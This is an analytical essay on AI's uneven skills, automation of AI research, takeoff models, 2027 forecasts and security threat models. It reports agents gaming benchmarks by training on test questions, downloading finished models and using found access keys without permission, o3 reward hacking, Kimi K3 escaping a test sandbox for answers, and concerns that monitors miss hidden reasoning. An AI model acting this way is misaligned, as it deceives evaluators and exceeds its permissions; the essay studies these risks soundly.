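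Good research judgement is harder to put into training data. Anthropic describes it as a sense of what is worth studying, which findings are reliable and when to give up on an approach. It is hard to learn from published papers because they usually present the experiments that worked and leave out the abandoned ones. Readers don't learn why a method's inventors preferred it to other ideas, or how long they should have persisted if it had failed.

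Coding agents may gradually fill this gap. When a researcher works through an agent, the session log records the failed attempts as well as the result. Companies with many researchers therefore have a growing private record of research decisions and their outcomes.

### Benchmarks of machine-learning work

On early benchmarks, AI did best on short tasks with a clear score. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program for a graphics chip or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, compares agents with the original human contestants in 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, agents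 try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code and are graded on 8,316 requirements.

| Benchmark | Best AI result at release, compared with people |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench, two hours per attempt | AI scored four times as high as the experts |
| RE-Bench, eight hours | Experts slightly ahead |
| RE-Bench, 32 hours in total over several attempts | Experts scored twice as high as AI |
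| MLE-bench | AI earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of contests |
| PaperBench, all 20 papers | AI met 21.0% of the weighted requirements; no human comparison |
| PaperBench, three papers | AI 26.6%, people with or studying for ML doctorates 41.4% after 48 hours |

In RE-Bench, the agents gained an early lead by trying ideas quickly, but the experts made better use of extra time. Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected that an AI able to solve the engineering tests available then would significantly speed up AI R&D. They also suggested harder, more open-ended tests and finer measurements of reliability.

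These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists RE-Bench among the tasks METR has used to measure time horizons, and RE-Bench's eight-hour attempts are much shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week. On CORE-Bench, where the AI reproduces a paper's results using the paper's code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench, where the agent has to write the code itself.

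A newer test, *PostTrainBench* (2026), covers post-training, the work that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It has to find data and choose a training method to raise the model's score on the benchmark. The best agent in the original study averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

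Later agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for several of them on one pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the general-purpose agents, and the table compares its work with the developer's.

| Target benchmark | Pretrained model | After GPT-5.6 Sol's training | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 0.0% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
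| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Writing short functions (HumanEval) | 6.1% | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.0% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4% | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average of seven benchmarks | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% |

On the weighted average, the agent closed 79% of the gap between the pretrained model and the developer's version. The agent had an easier task than the developer because it could target one benchmark at a time instead of making one assistant that is good at everything, but it had far less time and computing power.

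GPT-5.6 Sol did best on function calls, where a program can check the answer, and worst on open-ended requests, which have no exact answer to check. This fits the verifiability explanation, but the pattern varies by agent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 37.2% on open-ended requests and only 47.0% on function calls.

Some agents in the original study cheated by training on the test questions, downloading an already trained assistant instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Cheating is tempting on an ML benchmark because the score is a single number that the agent can raise in many ways. METR also found that o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench than on general software tasks.

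Researchers are now training models for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks that agents can carry out, so that a model can learn from their attempts. It also cites systems that raise PostTrainBench scores without changing the underlying model, for example by giving the agent separate stages for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. Weak scores from early 2026 may therefore reflect a lack of practice and good tools as much as any special difficulty of ML.

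### Judgement in real research

In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents ran a whole research project. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak model's own performance and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a result of 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

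The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people. More importantly, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The demonstration shows that agents can handle several steps of research together when someone else has decided what counts as success, but it is little evidence of whether they would have picked a question worth answering.

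Anthropic has also tested how well models make smaller choices. It reviewed sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

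This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A model could make the better choice in most of them and still choose worse than researchers on an average day. The sample of 129 moments also leaves a wide 95% confidence interval around the 64% figure, from about 56% to 72%. The comparison between models is more useful because both were tested on the same moments, and it suggests that Claude is improving at these everyday choices.

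Anthropic argues that AI may not need great judgement to be valuable, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much engineering does work this way, but when each attempt uses thousands of chips for weeks, deciding what to scale up is itself an important research choice.

### AI's share of research work

Claude led 26% of AI R&D at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to an estimate Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5.

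| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks while a person makes decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, under supervision |
| 5 | Works alone, with little or no human involvement |

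Anthropic's own models classified 26% of the company's work at level 4, over 90% at level 3 or higher and none at level 5, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026). More than 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

A Claude model may rate Claude's work too generously, or misjudge how much a person contributed outside the records it sees. 박정환 notes that outside verification would require a common method and a check of the rating model by third parties or other companies' models. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

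The steep rise since February could also exaggerate the change in ability. If AI gradually improved at 25 equally important tasks and went from collaborating to leading on all of them in the same few months, the index would rise steeply even though AI didn't suddenly improve at any of them. The index is good evidence that AI now handles much more of the work, but the increase from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as good at research.

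Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents were still working less time than the people. The median researcher who uses coding agents now consumes over $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth consume over $7,000 worth.

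These figures measure effort rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results.

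Companies also assess automated R&D as a possible danger. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. The 11-week assessment that METR published the same day found faster progress on well-defined tasks. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

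### Where ML work leads and where it trails

AI's lead over people is probably larger in some ML engineering than in most ordinary software work. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup on an ML task, far more than a researcher achieves in a day, whereas maintainers of ordinary software projects would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The contrast is partly due to the repairs coming from older models. It also depends on the ML task having a fixed goal and results that can be scored quickly and consistently. AI is also very good at ordinary software tasks with these features, such as porting a program.

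AI seems about as good at writing and running ML code as it is at similar work on other software. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. But a crash is easy to recognise. If the upgrade had only made the trained models slightly worse, Claude might have needed dozens of long runs to tell that anything was wrong.

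AI systems lag at ML work, compared with other software work, most clearly in designing experiments and interpreting the results. For example, GPT-6 Astra mistook failed runs for a finding in a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, and METR's staff had no use for the AI-designed evaluations. Customers would soon complain if a website often failed to respond, but the same fault in an experiment can produce a plausible result. AI excels at speeding up training code, which is also work on AI systems, so the speed and clarity of the feedback explain the difference better than the substrate argument does.

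AI systems are weak at choosing what to work on in both software and machine-learning engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude is far behind people at choosing goals for both engineering and research, and Planned Obsolescence judged in early 2026 that AI was still worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. But a poor choice can take longer to discover in machine learning, where a laboratory may have to train a large model before it learns that it chose the wrong idea. A software company can show a rough version of a new feature to customers within days and drop it if customers don't want it.

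## What the uneven profile implies for takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An AI that writes excellent code but chooses research questions badly could still help to start one, if it speeds up AI research enough for its successors to overcome the weakness. The argument has four premises:

1. AI R&D is mostly software work.
2. AI becomes very good at software before it becomes good at most other things.
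3. Faster AI R&D produces better AI sooner.
4. The better AI also does better in the domains where earlier AI was weak.

Yudkowsky made an early form of this argument when he proposed that programming skill can raise a mind's other abilities. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects summarises the version in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Developers first automate all research engineering, which gives them a "superhuman coder". From there, human researchers without AI help might need about five years to build an AI that can do all of AI research, but superhuman coders would shorten that time.

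AI has an early lead in software over design and office work, but not over mathematics. AI R&D is mostly software work in that researchers spend their days writing and running programs, but it also needs chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software, including algorithms and data, and half from more computing power. It also describes an AI's ability with a single number, so any improvement in its model counts as an improvement at everything, which takes the fourth premise for granted.

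### How progress could feed on itself

Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *E* all the research effort that has gone into it so far. A simple model links them by

*S* = *E*^*r*

where *r* is the number of times software doubles when total effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

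Once AI does the research, better software also increases the amount of research effort per day. To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 30 days.

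| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 days | 480 days | 42 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | 11 days |
| 2 | 21 days | 7.5 days | 1.3 days |

When *r* is 1, quality grows exponentially. When *r* is below 1, quality still grows, but more slowly than that. When *r* is above 1, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about nine months when *r* is 1.2. Real software can't become infinitely good, so Davidson and Houlden lower *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

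Acceleration is also more gradual in their full model. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and extra thinking can only partly replace experiments, so twice the AI labour produces less than twice the progress. Each doubling then takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, where *p* is 0.3 under their middle assumptions. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last, compared with 11% in the simple version.

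Progress can also accelerate for a long time without being fast, because a value of *r* above 1 does not determine how long the first doubling takes. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

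### Estimates of *r*

Davidson and Houlden think the best data for estimating *r* come from computer vision. Epoch AI found that each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments to this figure.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
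| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

They allow for values three times lower or higher, from 0.4 to 3.6, and give equal weight to equal ratios. With that weighting, about 58% of the range lies above 1, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. The estimate is only as reliable as the adjustments behind it, and the largest of them doubles *r* based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

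Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that put *r* between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for limited experiments. They also cite Epoch AI's figures for other kinds of software, which were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more doubtful. Measuring research effort in language models by the number of papers published in the field gives a central estimate of *r* above 1. But that count misses ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that one component of today's language models drew on heavily. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew at a continuously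 compounded rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and training efficiency at 1.1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, input grew at 1.15 a year, and *r* is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

That figure describes a period when computing was growing. If AI multiplies the labour but the number of chips stays the same, only labour's one-third share counts, and *r* falls to about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same reason, from 4 to 3. If they had divided the 4 by three instead and kept their other adjustments, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2. So whether progress accelerates in the model depends largely on how much clever researchers can achieve without more experiments.

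### Bottlenecks and computing power

A standard formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time taken up by the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and analysing results and 20 spent waiting for training runs. If AI does the coding and analysis 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.6 days and the whole project takes 21.6, an overall speed-up of about 4.6 times.

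| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Fifty times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

An uneven profile therefore greatly limits the overall speed-up. If an AI already does 80% of the work fifty times as fast, making it even faster at those tasks adds almost nothing to the overall speed-up, but extending the same ability to 95% of the work more than triples it. In AI R&D, the remaining work includes waiting for experiments and deciding which to run.

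Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but better researchers might shrink it. Davidson and Houlden cite an analysis, done for *AI 2027*, of how plentiful AI labour could do this by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and wasting less computing. AI researchers interviewed for the scenario thought that with a tenth of the computing power, their progress would be only 40% slower. Ho and Whitfill's figure of two-thirds for computing implies that the same cut would reduce effective research input to about a fifth. Input and progress aren't quite the same quantity, but the two estimates are far apart. The interviewed researchers gave opinions about a situation they hadn't experienced, while Ho and Whitfill infer their figure from how companies divide their spending. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, and by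 checking whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

There is some recent evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as before, while computing power kept growing at its old rate. The post attributed the change to RL and predicted that it would fade in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a large part of the computing budget. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months for November 2026 does not yet show such a slowdown. But all of these horizons come from software and related tasks, so they may exaggerate the speedup elsewhere.

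Even Davidson and Houlden, who expect a large effect, assume that labour has steeply diminishing returns. They imagine an AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but their formula gives a speed-up of only about 15 (30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 for faster thinking, times 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 for more copies). They then use a middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found the easy improvements.

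How long such a speed-up could last depends on how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ basic calculations, and that training an AI able to replace researchers might take 10²⁸, or 10,000 times as many. Allowing for error, they estimate that training could become more efficient by two to six factors of ten before AI learns as efficiently as a person. They add four to ten more because human learning is also inefficient. For example, people spend little of their lives studying their own field, and their lifespans limit how much they can learn. Effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total of 6 to 16 factors of ten leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

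Combined, these guesses give a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The simulation holds the number of chips constant, which tends to understate the speed of progress, but it also leaves out pauses for safety work or legal checks, which tends to overstate it.

### Research judgement and broad automation

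A badly chosen experiment wastes all the work and computing that go into it, so poor judgement can slow research more than Amdahl's law might suggest from the small share of a team's time spent choosing experiments. A laboratory can make up for poor judgement by testing many ideas if it has spare chips, and it can manage with fewer chips if its judgement is excellent. An AI that programs superbly but has neither spare chips nor excellent judgement would mostly produce well-written experiments that it lacks the computing to run. The shortage of computing and the weakness in judgement therefore make each other worse.

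Weak judgement may not slow AI progress much if, as Anthropic believes, most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks. Judgement may also improve like any other skill, as it seems to be doing in Anthropic's tests. It is less clear that models can learn judgement on the job, as people do. Stewart reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and saw little evidence that they learned from experience.

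Another objection is that research matters less than assumed here. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work broadly, not from R&D. Davidson and Houlden note that Erdil and Barnett also doubt a software-driven explosion could last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. In Davidson and Houlden's own model, several such gains are likely.

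AI might earn most of its money in offices and factories while research at a few companies still determined how fast it improved. Broad automation could also help that research, because the revenue would pay for chips and everyday use would show developers where their models fail. A rapid gain in AI ability wouldn't change the physical world as quickly. Stewart reports an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of nanotechnology and giant structures in space often assume only that AI will become more capable, without seriously analyzing how hard these things are to build.

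### Whether the lead in code would spread

Faster research leads to a general takeoff only if the resulting AI also improves outside software. The four explanations for AI's skill at code imply different ways that improvement would happen.

| Explanation of the lead | What could carry it to a weak domain | Where AI would stay weak longest |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The AI redesigns itself | Wherever the new design gives it no similar built-in advantage |
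| Training data | New data, or ways to learn from less of it | Where data come only from slow events, such as court cases |
| Verifiability | Better automatic graders | Where experts disagree or results take years |
| Developers' investment | Money and engineering time | Where few customers would pay |

If an AI drafts contracts badly, how quickly automated engineers could fix the weakness depends on its cause. If the AI lacks practice mainly because no company has paid for it, they could build thousands of legal exercises in weeks, and the weakness might disappear quickly. If it lacks good training text, they could also write synthetic examples, but these would be only as reliable as the checks on them. If the main obstacle is that it takes a long time to learn whether a contract works, more engineers would help much less.

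The investment explanation is the most favourable to a fast, general takeoff, because automated engineers would make investment cheaper in every field at once. Screen use improved once developers had a commercial reason to work on it, and Claude's weakness in advanced mathematics largely disappeared within months. But both are easy to check, so these improvements fit the verifiability explanation equally well. If that explanation is right, AI would next become strong wherever people can write a good grader. Writing graders takes some judgement, which models have been bad at, so the spread would slow in the fields where help from AI was most needed.

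If training data explains the uneven profile, much depends on whether AI researchers can find ways for models to learn from less data. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person takes in about a billion data points over 30 years. The main pretraining stage of Olmo 3 used nearly 6,000 times as many tokens. Tokens and moments of human experience are not equivalent, but if AI could close even part of that gap, domains with little text would be at less of a disadvantage. An AI that was good only at ML engineering could therefore, in principle, remove the cause of its weakness in other domains.

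The substrate argument puts the most weight on self-redesign and the least on transfer by other means. It suggests that an AI with mediocre general ability could, for a time, improve its own code faster than people can. Today's models are little evidence for this, since they have no special access to their own workings and gained much of their programming skill through practice.

Gains in one field could also transfer to others without anyone aiming for it. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL on mathematics raised programming scores by only a quarter as much as mathematics scores. If that ratio were typical, large gains in code would bring noticeable gains in other fields but leave the profile about as uneven as before.

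### If AI is weak at machine-learning work

If AI instead becomes excellent at ordinary software but remains poor at designing and interpreting ML experiments, programmers everywhere would produce more, while AI laboratories would still depend on human researchers and on buying chips. AI would change the wider economy before it greatly sped up its own development. People outside the laboratories would also have more warning than in a software-only explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that such an explosion might happen before most of the world noticed, and could leave economic and military power with a few companies or countries.

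A slower start doesn't rule out later acceleration by other routes. Davidson and colleagues consider three feedback loops, leaving aside any human decision to slow down.

| What AI improves | Their estimate of *r* | Chance that this alone sustains acceleration | Chance together with the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip designs | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

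In Davidson and colleagues' model, the *r* values of the feedback loops add up. Even if software contributed only 0.3, as Ho and Whitfill's calculation suggests, chip design could bring the total to more than 4. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect acceleration to be most likely through the loops that involve the most physical work. The first doublings would be slower, however, because testing a chip design takes longer than testing a program, and expanding production requires factories and, eventually, robots to build them. Such a takeoff would also be broader, because it needs AI to be good at manufacturing and robotics as well as code.

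This alternative has become less plausible for ML engineering, where AI now does well on tasks with a clear score, but it remains plausible for research judgement. Most likely, AI will greatly speed up the routine parts of AI R&D, while people's decisions and the supply of chips will limit how fast the rest can go.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his middle estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software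 engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the group's forecast dates in August, but it improved the method. The group previously had to guess which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. The method estimates how long the gain takes to double, where the gain is the speedup minus one. If AI makes engineers three times as fast, for example, the gain is two.

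Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a large change to their forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

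Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

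Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a much larger increase in research labour. If half of normal progress comes from more computing power, and that half hasn't accelerated, software must improve 2.4 times as fast. With the square-root returns that Davidson and Houlden assume for faster thinking, that would take nearly six times as much research labour.

Lifland and colleagues checked the forecast with several methods.

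| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much R&D AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
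| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because several use reports or estimates from the same company over the same few months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is also wide. If AI's share of the acceleration is kept at 80%, that range implies an AI-driven speed-up of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. The date in early 2027 needs particular caution. In a typical run of the full model that gives this date, AI's research judgement already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding no use for AI-designed evaluations. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up was 1.2 in May, gives a later date.

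However, most of the simple methods ignore the feedback from AI speeding up its own development, and including it would bring the dates forward. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. Their forecast that AI could beat experts at almost everything before 2028 requires both fast AI research and the spread of the resulting gains to law, management and design within months. The evidence for that spread is considerably weaker than the evidence for a speed-up in research.

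### Whether alignment research would keep up

Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Automated research could help with alignment as well as capabilities, but perhaps not equally. Suppose AI works fifty times as fast as people on 95% of capability research but on only 80% of alignment research. By Amdahl's law, capability research would become 14.5 times as fast and alignment research 4.6 times. These shares are invented, but they show how a modest difference in what AI can do could let capabilities advance much faster than alignment.

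The gap between automating capability research and automating alignment work depends on the kind of alignment work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate alignment experiments at about the same time as capability research, because both need much the same skills. An early example is the Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one, working towards a score people had chosen. Conceptual work, such as deciding what an aligned AI would be like and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no verifiable sign of progress. The third type is direct engineering, in which AI systems check training tasks and data or supervise another model during training.

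Automating the experiments first could be harmful if the measures are poor. Thousands of agents might raise an alignment score while making the model worse in ways the score misses. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people should put more effort into specifying what to measure, and less into speeding up alignment experiments, which will get faster anyway. Capability research has bad measures too, as the cheating on coding tests shows, but customers and engineers soon notice when a model that scored well can't do the job. A model that only appears aligned may show no sign of the problem until it has an opportunity to do harm.

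Better capabilities can also make alignment harder to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes growing concern at Anthropic that monitors will miss problems if they can read only a model's answers and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its working, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models' internal mechanisms, but it has turned towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activations. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, much of that work would arrive at about the same time as the systems it is meant to monitor.

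## What the uneven profile implies for security threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, the abilities they would use, the route they would take and the target. An AI that is much better at software than at other work makes some routes to harm practical long before others.

Serious harm often takes several abilities. Suppose an AI succeeds at the digital part of a plan with probability 0.9, at persuading people with probability 0.5 and at physical work with probability 0.02. (These numbers are invented.) If a plan needs all three, and success at one doesn't affect the others, its chance of success is

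0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009

When a plan needs both digital and physical work, the AI's weakest ability limits the plan's chance of success. Making the AI perfect at digital work would raise that chance only to 0.01, while raising its physical ability from 0.02 to 0.04 would double it. A plan that needs only digital work isn't limited this way, and its chance of success is 0.9.

Real abilities are correlated, since a model that does well at one thing tends to do well at others. That could raise the chance above 0.009, but never above 0.02, because a plan can't succeed more often than its least likely part. Repetition matters more, since a hundred independent attempts with a 0.009 chance each would give about a 60% chance of at least one success. An AI can repeat digital work at little expense, at least until someone notices, whereas every physical attempt takes time and materials.

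A human partner can also make up for an AI's weaknesses. Suppose a person has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at the digital part, 0.6 at persuasion and 0.7 at physical work, for an overall chance of 0.042 when working alone. If the AI does the digital part, where its chance is 0.9, and the person does the rest, the overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. That is nine times the person's chance alone and 42 times the AI's. An AI's clumsiness in the physical world therefore limits what it can do alone much more than what people can do with it.

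### Threats that come earlier

Attacks on computer systems are the clearest case, because every step can be digital. They can also do physical damage without the attacker doing any physical work. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some signatories have a commercial interest because they sell both AI and security products, but the tests described below support the warning.

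Flawed code inside AI companies is another early threat. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code that later models depend on, and a fault can do harm without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers submit 100 changes a week, 1% have a serious fault, and careful review catches 80% of those faults. About one serious fault gets through every five weeks. If AI raises the number of changes to 800 but people can still review only 100, about seven get through every week. AI reviewers that caught 80% of the faults in all 800 changes would cut this to 1.6 a week, which is still eight times the original rate.

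A model needs a motive as well as skill to commit sabotage. It might have a motive because someone tampered with it or because it acquired aims its developers didn't intend. Being good at code would make sabotage easier for such a model, but it is not evidence that a model would attempt it. The uneven profile means companies need to be able to rule out sabotage sooner than they otherwise would.

Some incidents have involved no attacker and no apparent intent to do harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. This resembles the reward hacking METR found in coding tests, but the consequences spread beyond the test.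 A threat model that includes only criminals and hostile states would miss such cases.

Other threats still depend on human help. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and many kinds of fraud or espionage depend on trust that people build in person. An AI can advise on these, and the calculation with the human partner shows how much that advice could matter, but a person has to take part, and that person may refuse, make mistakes or get caught.

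### If the profile levels out

The order of threats depends on the AI's skills staying uneven. The table adds two AIs to the invented example, one with the same average ability but equally good at all three skills, and one as good at everything as the original is at digital work.

| What the route needs | Uneven profile | Level profile, same average (0.47 each) | Level profile at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
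| Digital work only | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| Digital work and persuasion | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

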